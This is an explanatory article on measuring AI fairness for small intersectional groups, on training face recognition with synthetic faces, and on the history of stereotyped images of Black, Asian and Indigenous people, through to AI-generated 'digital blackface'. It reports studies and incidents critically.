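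The error can grow when the model learns from other groups how much weight to give a group's own data. Suppose the true approval rates in 119 of 120 groups typically differ from the additive predictions by 2 points, but in the last, a group of 40 people, the difference is 20 points. A model that correctly measured the spread across all 120 groups would give the last group's own data only about 11% of the weight and estimate its approval rate at 43% instead of 25%. If the additive predictions fit the other groups even better, the model would give this group's data less weight and hide more of the difference.

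Defenders of pooling can reply that MAIHDA and structured regression do not assume perfect additivity, because both have a term for each group that will capture any difference, given enough data. Researchers can also test for additivity by checking whether interaction terms improve the fit. Herlihy and colleagues did this for the error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on Black and white men and women. When they treated 4,282 audio clips as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. But the clips came from only 105 people, and when they averaged each person's clips first, race and gender still mattered but they found no evidence of an interaction. They caution that this does not show there is none.

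A purely additive result would not refute intersectionality either. Evans and colleagues distinguish the experiences that intersectionality describes from their measured effects on an outcome. Black women may face a distinct kind of discrimination whose effect is no larger than the effects of racism and sexism added together. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that researchers still dispute what MAIHDA can show about intersectional disadvantage. A developer who only wants accurate predictions doesn't need to settle that dispute, but does need to know whether the additive pattern holds for the group in question.

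The smaller the group, the harder it is to test whether an additive prediction is accurate. With 40 Black women and a predicted approval rate of 45%, a test at the conventional 5% significance level would detect the error about seven times in ten if the true rate were 25%, but only about one time in five if it were 35%. A test of true positive rates would have to rely on 8 people. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups in the share of true cases missed, and concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question.

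Such tests can also show interactions that don't exist. In one set of artificial data, the outcome depended only on each group's average number of diagnoses, yet the test showed a strong interaction between age and race. This probably happened because small samples gave inaccurate averages for some groups.

Choosing the method that predicts best overall does not solve the problem either. Kawano and colleagues developed a way to compare pooling methods using a single sample, and in one demonstration on conversations with chatbots it ranked seven methods correctly. But they weighted each category by its share of the conversations, so a method could fail a very small group completely and still rank first. An auditor should therefore report the group's own rate and interval next to the pooled estimate, so readers can see how far the related groups have moved the estimate.

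A developer can avoid much of the objection by using data on members of the same intersectional group from other datasets. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) considers several organizations that use the same AI model and each want to know how well it works for small groups. Its method combines terms for each identity with a separate term for each intersection, and it can use the other organizations' results for the same groups. Each organization has to share only summary statistics, such as group averages and counts, not individual records. Adding even one other organization's results made the estimates more accurate than those from competing methods. Ten lenders with 40 older Black women each would have 400 between them. If the model performed poorly for these women at every lender, the combined results could show it without assuming that the effects of race, gender and age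 add up. This helps less if the lenders' customers differ greatly or if the model performs poorly at only one lender.

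## Generated faces and the accuracy of face recognition

Lenders can combine counts of older Black women without exchanging anyone's records, but a face-recognition model has to learn from pictures, and it may need millions. Developers have mostly copied these from the web without asking the people shown, who are disproportionately white. Generated faces could help with both the lack of consent and the imbalance, because a developer could make as many pictures of a small group as training requires without photographing anyone.

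Most of the experiments concern face verification, in which a model decides whether two pictures show the same person. A neural network converts each picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the model reports a match if two embeddings are similar enough. Training therefore needs several pictures of each person in different poses and lighting. The model can make a false match between two different people or miss a match between two pictures of the same person. Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?* reports at least eight wrongful arrests that followed false matches. Seven of the people arrested were Black men.

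### Four ways to make a face

A developer can edit a photograph so that the person appears to belong to another group. Yucer and colleagues did this with a CycleGAN, which learns from one set of photographs for each group. One network translates faces from the first group to the second, another translates them back, and the two are trained together to reproduce the original picture after both steps. The two sets need not show the same people, but the method needs real photographs of the target group, usually hundreds or more. Every edited picture also starts from a photograph of a real person, and some critics object to altering a face's race at all.

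Another method works inside a generator. StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, turns a list of 512 random numbers into a picture. Each possible list is a point in the generator's latent space, and nearby points usually produce similar faces. In 2021 Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues used the latent space of an older generator, Progressive GAN, to stop models from treating gender as a clue to other attributes. Suppose most of the people wearing hats in the training photographs are men. The researchers found one flat boundary in latent space between faces that a classifier labels male and female, and another between faces with and without hats. They then paired each point z with a new point:

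z′ = z − 2 × (g·z + b) / (1 − (g·a)²) × (g − (g·a)a)

Here g and a are unit vectors perpendicular to the gender and hat boundaries, respectively, and g·z + b is the point's distance from the gender boundary. The new point lies equally far on the other side of that boundary, and its position relative to the hat boundary does not change. A generated man in a hat therefore gets a female counterpart in a hat. This method needs no new photographs of women, but the generator can produce only the kinds of faces it learned from its original photographs.

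Rendering builds faces with computer graphics. In *Fake it till you make it* (2021), Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues began with 3D scans of 511 people. They fitted a many-dimensional bell curve to the scanned face shapes, drew new shapes from it, and covered each with one of 200 sets of skin textures from the scans. Artists supplied the hair and clothes. The resulting 100,000 pictures were for training models to locate facial features, not to recognize people. Microsoft later rendered a million faces for recognition in *DigiFace-1M*. Researchers still use the earlier set, and *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026), for example, pretrains an image generator on it.

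The fourth method uses diffusion models to generate faces of new people. In DCFace, a generator used in several experiments below, one diffusion model makes the face of a new person, and a second combines it with the pose and lighting of real photographs to produce more pictures of that person. Developers can also ask a text-to-image model for a face of a given race, age and gender. Diffusion models don't need photographs of a particular group when they generate faces, but they too were trained on photographs of real people. According to Science News, generators need thousands of real pictures rather than the millions that a recognition model needs.

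### How unequal the raw material is

Jain, Dholakia and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Demographically Unbiased Image Generation From an Existing Biased StyleGAN*, generated 10,000 random faces with StyleGAN2. A classifier labeled 26 of them Indian, 171 African and more than 6,500 Caucasian. Collecting 1,000 Indian or Black faces by random sampling took over 12 hours.

The researchers sped up the collection of faces by searching outward from a single face. The search draws random points until classifiers assign a face to the target group, then shifts that point slightly in random directions. It keeps a new point if it is farther from the start and its face still belongs to the group, then repeats from there. With this method, collecting 1,000 faces took 32 minutes or less for any group. The researchers generated 50,000 synthetic people for each of six racial groups, nearly 50 times as many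 Indian and African people as the generator's training photographs contained.

All 50,000 generated faces are variations on what the generator learned from about a thousand people. Jain and colleagues expect less variety in minority groups and still less at intersections. They found very few Middle Eastern women, either because the generator rarely makes them or because the classifier rarely recognizes them. A classifier that is right about race, gender and age 90% of the time each gets all three right only 73% of the time, if its errors are independent. The search also discards any face that the classifier fails to place in the group, so the generated members may look more alike than the real ones.

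Other generators are similarly unbalanced. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, by Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Cagliari, reports that three sets of 10,000 synthetic people each included between 141 and 580 Africans. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited eight text-to-image models and found that all eight produced faces whose racial mix was far from that of the world's population.

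All these counts depend on classifiers, because generated people cannot report a race, and classifiers disagree. One of the Cagliari sets came from a generator trained on the same photographs as StyleGAN2, yet it had 1,973 Indian faces in 10,000, about 76 times as many as Jain and colleagues found. Both the generators and the labels differ. The Cagliari classifier had only four groups, so it had to sort Latino and Middle Eastern faces into those. The problem also affects real photographs. CASIA-WebFace, a standard training set of celebrities, is 7.2% Indian according to figures that Atzori and colleagues cite and 1.29% according to *Bias and Diversity* (2024). Whether a dataset counts as balanced may therefore depend on the classifier used.

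Rendering avoids some of this because Wood and colleagues' volunteers reported their own ethnicity. But if a group made up 6% of the 511 volunteers, its face shapes would come from about 30 scans and its skin from about 12 sets of textures, however many pictures the computer rendered. Wood and colleagues also chose shape, skin and hair independently, so one person's skin can end up on a face shape more common in another group. Synthetic census records can have a similar flaw when each column matches the real data but the relationships between columns do not.

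Asking a text-to-image model for equal numbers of faces from each group balances the groups more easily than it produces varied faces. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) tried this with Flux.2 in *SynthFaces*. Their measure of imbalance, which is zero when all groups are the same size, fell from 0.891 to 0.101. But the faces also became more alike, with the average distance between each face and the one most similar to it falling from 0.257 to 0.201.

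Their own generator, ID-Flow, scored 0.751. It learns how the embeddings of about 50,000 real faces are distributed, then draws new embeddings for a chosen race, age and gender. A diffusion model turns these into pictures. But the new faces were too alike for combinations of race, age and gender that were rare among the real faces. After the researchers removed near-duplicates and faulty pictures, about 15,000 of the 28,000 generated people remained.

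### A smaller gap at lower accuracy

Science News reported that training on balanced synthetic faces reduced average accuracy from 85% to 75% but cut the variation between racial groups to a third. The original study, *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, by Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues, supports both figures. The researchers used two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, to generate 200 faces for each of 56 combinations of seven ages, four races and two genders. They then used other generators to make more pictures of each of these 11,200 people. For comparison, they used real and synthetic datasets with about 10,000 people each.

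They trained the same kind of network on each dataset and tested it on Racial Faces in the Wild, a benchmark with 6,000 pairs of real photographs for each of four groups. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are some of the results, in percent, with the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies as the measure of spread:

| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Spread |
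|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, WebFace | 81.8 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 3.03 |
| Real, CASIA-WebFace | 87.4 | 85.1 | 92.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 2.56 |
| Synthetic, DCFace, unbalanced | 73.3 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 4.67 |
| Synthetic, Stable Diffusion, balanced | 74.6 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 1.06 |
| Synthetic, Flux, balanced | 68.3 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 2.25 |

The model was less accurate for every group when trained on the balanced Stable Diffusion faces than when trained on the real faces in WebFace. In 1,000 pairs of African faces, it would make 254 mistakes instead of 182. The accuracy gap between groups narrowed because mistakes on white faces increased even more, from 99 to 228. After training on synthetic faces, the model was less accurate for its best group than it was for its worst group after training on real faces.

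Part of this narrowing follows from the lower accuracy. A model that guessed would score 50% for every group and have no spread. If each group's margin over guessing had shrunk in the same proportion, the spread would have fallen from 3.03 to about 2.2. The further fall to 1.06 suggests that the synthetic faces made the model's performance more even.

It is less clear that balance was the cause. Korshunov and colleagues used the same prompts for both text-to-image models, yet the spread was more than twice as large with Flux as with Stable Diffusion. The prompts asked for white, Black, East Asian and Hispanic faces but not Indian faces, and the recognition model trained on Stable Diffusion images was still slightly more accurate on Indian faces than on African or Asian ones. The researchers note that Stable Diffusion's pictures look more like ordinary snapshots, while Flux tends to make polished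 portraits, and this difference may matter as much as the number of faces in each group.

The researchers balanced age, race and gender together but measured bias by race alone, so the results do not show whether older Black women benefited. The training labels came from the prompts, so a picture counted as one of a Black woman if the researchers had asked for one.

The loss was larger on a harder benchmark. With a cut-off that allows one false match in 10,000 pairs of different people, the model trained on WebFace recognized 89.5% of true matches and the one trained on Stable Diffusion faces recognized 58.6%. A model trained on another Stable Diffusion dataset recognized only 27.0%, although that dataset had the best score of any synthetic set on a measure that subtracts the spread in accuracy from the average. Korshunov and colleagues attribute much of the general loss to synthetic people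 looking too much alike, which makes it harder for a network to learn to tell people apart.

### Balancing the same generator, with different results

*Fairer Analysis and Demographically Balanced Face Generation for Fairer Face Verification*, by Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024), tested intersections by balancing DCFace across eight combinations of gender and ethnicity. A second version also varied age and pose. Each training set had about 10,000 people with 50 pictures each. They also tried the simpler remedies of resampling and reweighting. One measure of the gap in their main results on Racial Faces in the Wild is the largest difference between any two of the eight groups in either the true-match or the false-match rate.

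| Training faces | Accuracy (%) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, BUPT, balanced by ethnicity | 89.5 | 11.9 |
| Real, CASIA-WebFace | 85.1 | 22.0 |
| CASIA-WebFace, resampled | 79.9 | 18.8 |
| CASIA-WebFace, reweighted | 74.0 | 22.8 |
| Synthetic, DCFace | 75.6 | 32.7 |
| DCFace, resampled | 72.3 | 36.7 |
| DCFace, reweighted | 72.7 | 33.4 |
| DCFace, balanced by gender and ethnicity | 76.4 | 13.7 |
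| DCFace, also varied by age and pose | 77.3 | 14.6 |

Here, balancing a synthetic dataset more than halved the gap and slightly raised accuracy. This is better evidence for balancing than Korshunov and colleagues' comparison, because the balanced and unbalanced faces came from the same generator. Resampling and reweighting did much worse. Reweighting the real photographs lowered accuracy by 11 points without narrowing the gap.

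A separate analysis estimated how much more often the model falsely matched two African faces than two white ones, with gender, age and pose held constant. The difference was 35 points with ordinary DCFace and about the same with reweighting. It fell to 22 with resampling and 12 with balanced generation. Twelve points is still a very large gap, and the researchers acknowledge that African faces remained at a disadvantage with every method. The analysis estimated the effects of ethnicity and gender separately, without an interaction term, so it could not detect a disadvantage specific to Black women. The gap in the table covers the eight intersections, but it is a single maximum, so it does not show which groups produced it.

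The model trained on balanced real photographs was more accurate than any trained on synthetic faces, and its accuracy differed least between groups. Training on synthetic faces led to a smaller difference between groups in how often the model declared a match on this benchmark, but real faces did better on the other two. The study used the benchmark's ethnicity labels where available and otherwise inferred ethnicity and gender with the FairFace classifier. For the training faces, it averaged FairFace's results over all of a person's pictures to reduce errors.

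Atzori and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about balancing. They trained on 5,000 people at a time, with 1,250 from each of four ethnic groups in the balanced sets. A classifier labeled the synthetic faces and guided the generation of missing ones. These results, from training without extra distortions of the pictures, use the same benchmark and measure of spread as Korshunov and colleagues:

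| Training faces | African | Caucasian | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced | 81.3 | 89.8 | 84.1 | 3.62 |
| Real, BUPT, balanced | 68.1 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 2.83 |
| Synthetic, ExFaceGAN, balanced | 58.0 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.04 |
| Synthetic, DCFace, balanced | 70.0 | 82.2 | 76.2 | 4.45 |
| Synthetic, IDiff-Face, balanced | 72.0 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 3.32 |

All three balanced synthetic sets produced lower accuracy than the unbalanced photographs, and the DCFace set also had a wider spread. Combining 5,000 real people from BUPT with 5,000 synthetic ones from IDiff-Face, another diffusion generator, gave an average accuracy of 82.8% and a spread of 2.33. An unbalanced set of 10,000 real celebrities gave an average of 89.3% and a spread of 2.91. Accuracy was more even across groups with the mixed set, but higher for every group with the celebrity set. For African faces,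 it was 87.5% with the celebrity set and 79.5% with the mixed set.

These studies compare balanced synthetic faces with real ones, not with the same synthetic faces before balancing, so they do not isolate the effect of balancing. The training procedure also seems to affect accuracy a great deal. Atzori and colleagues reached only 76.8% with 10,000 people from BUPT, while Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues reached 89.5% with about the same number.

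The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement about DCFace. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy varied between groups, and balancing hardly improved that score, which went from 42.7 to between 41.6 and 42.2. Two groups can have similar accuracy even if one has mostly false matches and the other mostly missed matches, a difference that matters greatly if a false match can lead to an arrest. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues also used a different technique, taking each generated person's pose and lighting from photographs of people of the same gender and ethnicity because training was unreliable otherwise. Atzori and colleagues balanced their faces by ethnicity alone, so their study doesn't test any intersection.

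### Near-equal miss rates in SynthFaces

In the *SynthFaces* study, Karpukhin and colleagues trained a recognition model on 500,000 generated pictures of 10,000 people, balanced by race, age and gender. They compared it with models trained on two other synthetic sets, Vec2Face and HyperFace. They set each model's cut-off so that it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people, then divided the miss rate of the worst-off racial group by the overall miss rate. A ratio of 1 means that no group's miss rate is above the overall rate. Averaged over five benchmarks, the ratio was 1.10 for SynthFaces, 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face. But SynthFaces was less accurate, averaging 76.4%, compared with 88.4% for HyperFace and 93.5% for Vec2Face.

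The ratio is misleadingly low for an inaccurate model, because a model cannot miss more than 100% of any group's matches. If it misses 80% overall, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. On a benchmark that compares frontal and profile views, SynthFaces had an AUC of 0.803. If its similarity scores roughly follow bell curves, it would miss more than nine in ten true matches at this strict cut-off, and its ratio could hardly have been much higher than the reported 1.06. The near-equal miss rates on that benchmark are therefore probably little more than a result of the model missing most matches in every group.

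More convincing evidence comes from a benchmark balanced across four races and two genders, with labels assigned by people. The other five benchmarks used race labels from FairFace and compared accuracy by race alone. On the balanced benchmark, the difference in accuracy between groups was 4.3 percentage points for SynthFaces, 6.8 for HyperFace and 8.7 for Vec2Face. The recognition networks and numbers of training pictures varied, so the faces may not account for all of the variation in these results. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that a model trained on balanced data may be less accurate on benchmarks of mostly white faces, and mention that their model was at an earlier stage of training.

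### When equal accuracy is not a gain

Fairness requires more than equal accuracy for every group, because developers could achieve that without synthetic faces by making a model worse for some groups. For example, they could take Korshunov and colleagues' WebFace model and reverse about one in ten of its answers about white faces, one in 20 about Indian faces and one in 30 about Asian faces. All four groups would then have an accuracy of about 81.8%. Every group would do better than with the balanced Stable Diffusion model, but accuracy for African faces would not improve on the original WebFace model. Philosophers use the term leveling down for achieving equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. The Stable Diffusion model is even worse in this respect, because accuracy fell for African faces too.

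There are still arguments for equal error rates. If white people suffered as many false matches as Black people, governments and companies might be quicker to fix the system or stop using it. Unequal errors can also add to existing disadvantages, as the record of wrongful arrests suggests. But a Black man whom the police wrongly identify gains nothing when white men run a similar risk, and the risk to Black men may also have increased. This is even clearer with unlocking a phone, where one person's failure does not help anyone else.

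Jain and colleagues trained one model, ElasticFace, on their balanced synthetic faces and then on real photographs. Compared with training on the real photographs alone, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 77.1% for Africans, from 71.3% to 76.2% for Asians, from 75.0% to 81.1% for Indians and from 77.8% to 84.6% for Caucasians. The gap between the best and worst groups also grew, from 6.9 to 8.4 percentage points. A developer should look at each group's accuracy before looking at the gap, because judging by the gap alone would have meant rejecting a change that helped every group. With two other models, the same approach raised accuracy and narrowed the gap. These tests were by race and not by combinations of race and gender, but adding synthetic faces to real photographs seems more promising than replacing the photographs with them.

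Higher accuracy can also reduce inequality directly. Science News reports that the best current systems are nearly 99.9% accurate across skin tones, ages and genders, which leaves little room for a large difference between groups in percentage points. One group could still have several times as many errors as another, and even rare errors add up when police compare one face with millions. Civil rights advocates worry that very accurate systems could track people everywhere. Kotwal replies that a less accurate system is likely to track the wrong people. This is a good reason not to treat errors as a safeguard, but it does not justify the tracking.

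Better generators may reduce the loss of accuracy. *VariFace* (2024) reports 94.05% accuracy for a model trained on balanced synthetic faces, 0.65 points below one trained on a same-sized dataset of real photographs. Korshunov and colleagues object that the real photographs came from CASIA-WebFace and that the comparison left out the harder benchmarks. In their own tests, a model trained on CASIA-WebFace recognized only 15.9% of true matches on one of those benchmarks, so coming close to its accuracy may not be much of an achievement.

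A developer needs photographs of real members of a group to find out whether a model works for them, whatever faces it was trained on. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) favors synthetic faces for training but considers synthetic test sets weaker. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) uses a synthetic test of face recognition to illustrate diversity-washing, in which a developer responds only superficially to a complaint about representation. If a generator makes Middle Eastern women look too much alike, or rarely generates them, a test on its faces cannot show how well the model recognizes the women the generator leaves out.

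## The history of images made of particular groups

Some critics would object to generated faces even if a model trained on them recognized everyone accurately, largely for historical reasons. Since the early nineteenth century, outsiders have made images of Black, Asian, Indigenous, disabled and transgender people, mostly for other outsiders. These image-makers have mocked the groups, exposed people without their consent, ranked people by their faces, and staged scenes to match what viewers expected. They have also used images of a group instead of paying its members. One image can involve several of these wrongs, but they harm different people and need different remedies.

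### Ridicule

*AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions* (Greene, 2026) traces today's racist videos to Thomas D. Rice, a white performer who blackened his face in the 1830s and played a shuffling character called Jim Crow. Blackface minstrelsy became one of the most popular entertainments in the United States. White men performed it, at first mainly for working-class white audiences in northern cities, and portrayed Black people as lazy, foolish and content with slavery. In 1848 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass wrote that the performers had "stolen from us a complexion denied to them by nature" to make money. By the end of the century, Americans were calling the laws that segregated Black people "Jim Crow" laws.

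The practice moved into film. In *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), white actors in blackface played Black men as sexual predators, and the Ku Klux Klan were the heroes. The economist Desmond Ang found in 2023 that lynchings and race riots rose sharply in counties when the film arrived, and that these counties had more Klan support in the 1920s. This is unusually direct evidence that a racist film can lead to violence, although it does not separate the effect of the makeup from that of the story.

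White actors also played East Asian characters, a practice now known as yellowface. In *Breakfast at Tiffany's* (1961), Mickey Rooney wore false teeth to play a bad-tempered Japanese neighbor for laughs. The filmmakers didn't need to photograph a Japanese person to create this caricature. Because it mocked Japanese people in general, no individual's consent could have made it acceptable.

### Forced exposure

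In March 1850, Joseph Zealy, a photographer in Columbia, South Carolina, made pictures of seven enslaved people for Louis Agassiz, a Harvard zoologist who wanted evidence for his belief that human races had separate origins. The seven included a man named Renty and his daughter Delia. Zealy photographed them partly or wholly undressed, and they were in no position to refuse. Agassiz showed the pictures to a scientific club in Cambridge but seems never to have published them. They lay largely forgotten until museum staff found them in a Harvard attic in 1976. Harvard later put Renty's picture on the cover of a book about photography and anthropology.

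Tamara Lanier, who says she is descended from Renty, sued Harvard in 2019 for the pictures and for damages. In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected her claim to own them. It reasoned that people generally do not own photographs of themselves, so their descendants cannot inherit them. But the court let her pursue a claim that Harvard had caused her emotional distress by how it treated her and the pictures. Lanier and Harvard settled in May 2025, and Harvard agreed to give up the pictures of all seven people, which were to go to the International African American Museum in Charleston. The financial terms remained private. The ruling on ownership still stands, so the case did not establish that descendants have a right to such images.

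More recently, researchers led by Karl Ricanek at the University of North Carolina Wilmington collected training data for face recognition from YouTube videos in which 38 transgender people had recorded the changes in their faces during hormone therapy. The researchers wanted software to recognize a person before and after such changes, which might have made it more accurate for transgender people. In 2017 The Verge reported that people in the dataset had not known about it. Os Keyes and Jeanie Austin later found that the researchers had kept copies of the videos, including some that their owners had since taken down, in an unprotected online folder.

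Unlike Renty and Delia, the YouTubers chose to film themselves and publish the videos. But they did so largely to help other transgender people, and a copy in a research dataset could reveal someone's history after that person had removed the original. This danger is greater for a small group, because a researcher who wants enough examples may end up collecting videos from most of the members who have ever posted any.

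### Ranking people by appearance

Physiognomy is the belief that a face reveals its owner's character. In the late 1870s Francis Galton, an English scientist, tried to put it on a firmer footing by averaging faces. He obtained photographs of convicts from the director of English prisons and sorted them by crime. He then lined up the eyes in several portraits and exposed them one after another on a single photographic plate. If a normal portrait needed 80 seconds and he had eight of them, each got 10 seconds. To a first approximation, the brightness at each point of the composite was therefore an average:

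brightness in composite = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₈) / 8

Galton hoped his composite portraits would reveal a criminal type. In a composite of eight faces, a scar on one man's cheek would appear at an eighth of its strength, so only the features the faces shared stayed sharp. The composites instead looked more respectable than the men in them, and Galton conceded that "the common humanity that underlies them has prevailed".

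In the 1880s Galton made composite photographs of Jewish boys at a London school for Joseph Jacobs, a Jewish scholar who wanted to study Jewish features. Galton wrote that the boys seemed to be "coolly appraising me at market value", a remark that reflects his expectations more than their faces. Jacobs saw nothing so mercenary in the same pictures. An average of faces looks like a measurement but does not measure character, and viewers can read into it whatever they already believe about the group.

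Galton also coined the word *eugenics* in 1883 for the improvement of human populations through selective breeding. American states later sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Officials relied more on family histories and intelligence tests than on composite portraits, but the portraits were part of the same effort to sort people into better and worse stock.

Machine learning has revived the idea that faces reveal criminality. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained models on identity photographs of Chinese men and reported that the best model distinguished convicted criminals from other men with about 90% accuracy. Critics pointed out that the two sets of photographs came from different sources, and that the non-criminals appeared to be smiling slightly and were more likely to wear white collars. Such a system could harm people it wrongly marked as criminals even if no one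 ever displayed their pictures.

### Staged authenticity

Edward Curtis photographed Native Americans for *The North American Indian*, published in 20 volumes between 1907 and 1930. The banker J. P. Morgan paid for much of the fieldwork, and the expensive sets went mainly to libraries and wealthy collectors. Curtis wanted to record ways of life he believed were vanishing, so he often left out evidence that his subjects lived in the twentieth century. He sometimes supplied costumes, and he retouched one picture of two Piegan men in a lodge to remove a clock between them.

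The pictures supported a belief that Native Americans were disappearing, at a time when the government was breaking up their land and sending their children to boarding schools. They also set a standard of authenticity that living people could fail to meet, so that to many viewers a Piegan man with a clock looked less like an Indian than one without.

Many of Curtis's subjects, however, worked with him for their own reasons, and some were paid. In his 1914 film about the Kwakwaka'wakw people of British Columbia, members of the community performed ceremonial dances that Canadian law then prohibited. Their descendants have since used the film, and other communities have used his photographs and recordings, to learn about their own families and traditions.

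Generated images can also misrepresent a group, and they have no subjects who could object or take part. In January 2026 Tamika Worrell, a scholar of Indigenous studies in Australia, criticized a social media account called Bush Legend. In its videos an AI-generated Aboriginal man, sometimes painted with ochre, presented facts about Australian wildlife. The account's creator was reportedly a South African living in New Zealand. Even if the facts were correct, the man's appearance gave them a cultural authority that no Aboriginal person had lent them. A developer who generates faces of a small Indigenous group could make a similar error on a larger scale, because pictures that match the stereotype may pass a quality check more easily than accurate ones.

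### Displacement

In 1937 MGM released *The Good Earth*, about a family of Chinese farmers. Anna May Wong, then the best-known Chinese American actress, had wanted the female lead. But the studio had cast Paul Muni, a white actor, as the male lead, and Hollywood's production code discouraged romance between actors of different races. The part went to Luise Rainer, a white actress, who won an Academy Award for it. The film was fairly sympathetic to its characters, so the complaint was less about ridicule than about the studio profiting from a story about Chinese people while keeping Chinese American actors out of the main parts.

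Shudu, a computer-generated Black fashion model, drew a similar complaint. Cameron-James Wilson, a white British photographer, created her in 2017, and many people who saw her on Instagram thought she was a real woman. The fashion house Balmain used her in a campaign the following year. Wilson said he did not mean her to replace real models, and he later worked with Black women on the project, including a writer who created Shudu's voice. Critics replied that a white man was earning money and attention from a Black woman's appearance in an industry that had long hired few Black women. A loss is harder to prove here than in Wong's case, because nobody can name the model who would have had the job.

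Generated performers have made this a wider labor dispute. The creator of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who appears to be white, presented her as a new kind of performer. The American actors' union responded that it was "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics" (Fortune, 2025). Greene, who publishes researched articles on Black history, describes competing with accounts that can generate a week of Black history content in an afternoon, some of it entirely invented. Greene also objects to companies that sell synthetic Black voices without paying the people whose recordings they used.

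Being replaced by generated images affects any performer, but it can do more damage to a group that has only recently begun to get the work. If a company stops hiring Black models because it can generate images of Black people, its advertisements may look as diverse as before, but Black models lose the income.

### The origin and reach of "digital blackface"

Joshua Lumpkin Green introduced the term "digital blackface" in a 2006 master's thesis about technology that lets people who are not Black take on Black identities. One of his examples was the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, in which players act out violence through a Black protagonist. Lauren Michele Jackson brought the term to many more readers in a 2017 Teen Vogue article about reaction GIFs, the short looping clips people post to express a feeling. She argued that white people often choose GIFs of Black people for the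 most exaggerated reactions, much as minstrel shows presented Black people as constantly excitable.

Later writers applied the term "digital blackface" to a Snapchat filter that gave users Bob Marley's dreadlocks and darker skin, to non-Black people using popular audio clips of Black speakers, and, by 2023, to AI-generated models. Tosaya's *The Rise of Digital Misogynoir-Face* (2022) extends it to Black male comedians who play stereotyped Black women, although most definitions require someone who is not Black. By the end of 2025, *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (Axios, 2025) was using it for people who create Black or brown characters online for attention. A researcher quoted in *AI-generated videos could worsen racism on the internet, experts say* (Black Explosion News, 2025) called its spread to generated video "a pretty inevitable next step".

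Some people think the term now covers too much. Minstrel performers impersonated Black people to mock them, whereas someone who posts a GIF of Oprah Winfrey looking surprised is not pretending to be her and may well admire her. If both count as blackface, the word loses much of its force, and people anxious to avoid the charge might stop sharing pictures of Black people altogether, which would not improve representation. Jackson wanted people who are not Black to notice which of these images they chose and why, but she did not ask them to stop sharing them.

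This objection is fairly strong against applying the term to ordinary GIFs, but much weaker against generated videos. Someone who posts a GIF cannot change what the person in it did, whereas someone who prompts a video generator decides what an invented Black woman looks like, how she speaks and what she says, just as Rice decided how Jim Crow would behave. The definition is still hard to apply in practice, because the race of an anonymous account's owner is often unknown. If a video makes viewers despise Black women, that harm also doesn't depend on the race of the person who wrote the prompt.

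### Invented women and food benefits

In the fall of 2025, a government shutdown threatened payments from SNAP, the program that helps about 42 million Americans buy food. Videos then spread showing AI-generated Black women boasting about selling their benefits or complaining about losing them. According to Greene, users made the videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In one, a woman tells a reporter that she sells her monthly benefits for $1,200. Duke (2025), in *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, traced it to a TikTok channel that labeled its videos as AI-generated.

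On October 31, Fox News published an article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown", which treated AI-generated videos as real complaints. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* reports that Fox then rewrote the article to say that AI videos had gone viral, and acknowledged the error. The technology blog Techdirt objected that Fox had replaced the text at the same URL and kept the original publication time instead of issuing a proper correction.

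The health research organization KFF found that several such videos had gained millions of views within days. It noted that news reports had linked them to the "welfare queen", the stereotype of Black women as benefits cheats. White Americans are the largest racial group among SNAP recipients, at 37% by Greene's figures. Viewers can learn from a correction or label that a particular woman was invented, but this may do little about the stereotype, since someone who already believes it can treat the video as an illustration of something true.

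Other videos made no attempt to deceive, so they are close to minstrelsy in its original form. Defender Network describes pages with hundreds of thousands of followers that show gorillas as sexualized caricatures of Black women, with blonde wigs, long nails and exaggerated slang. Real people have also been targets. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that OpenAI paused Sora videos of King after his daughter complained. In January 2026, according to Greene, the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, an activist arrested at a protest, with her skin darkened and tears added.

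### Accounts posing as Black women

Some people run accounts for AI-generated characters for months, as if the characters were real influencers. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* (2026) summarizes an investigation that found more than 100 such accounts, run from 34 countries. All of them depicted Black women and were sexual. Hill (2026) reported in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* that in June 2026 the two platforms were taking steps to remove AI influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent.

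Taking content from real women is a narrower offense than posing as a Black woman. If an operator copies a dancer's video and replaces her face, the dancer loses control of her performance and perhaps some income, and she can ask for the video's removal. A generated character with no identifiable source may mislead and stereotype just as much, but no particular woman has an obvious claim. A consent rule would therefore deal with accounts that copy real women more easily than with accounts that use such characters.

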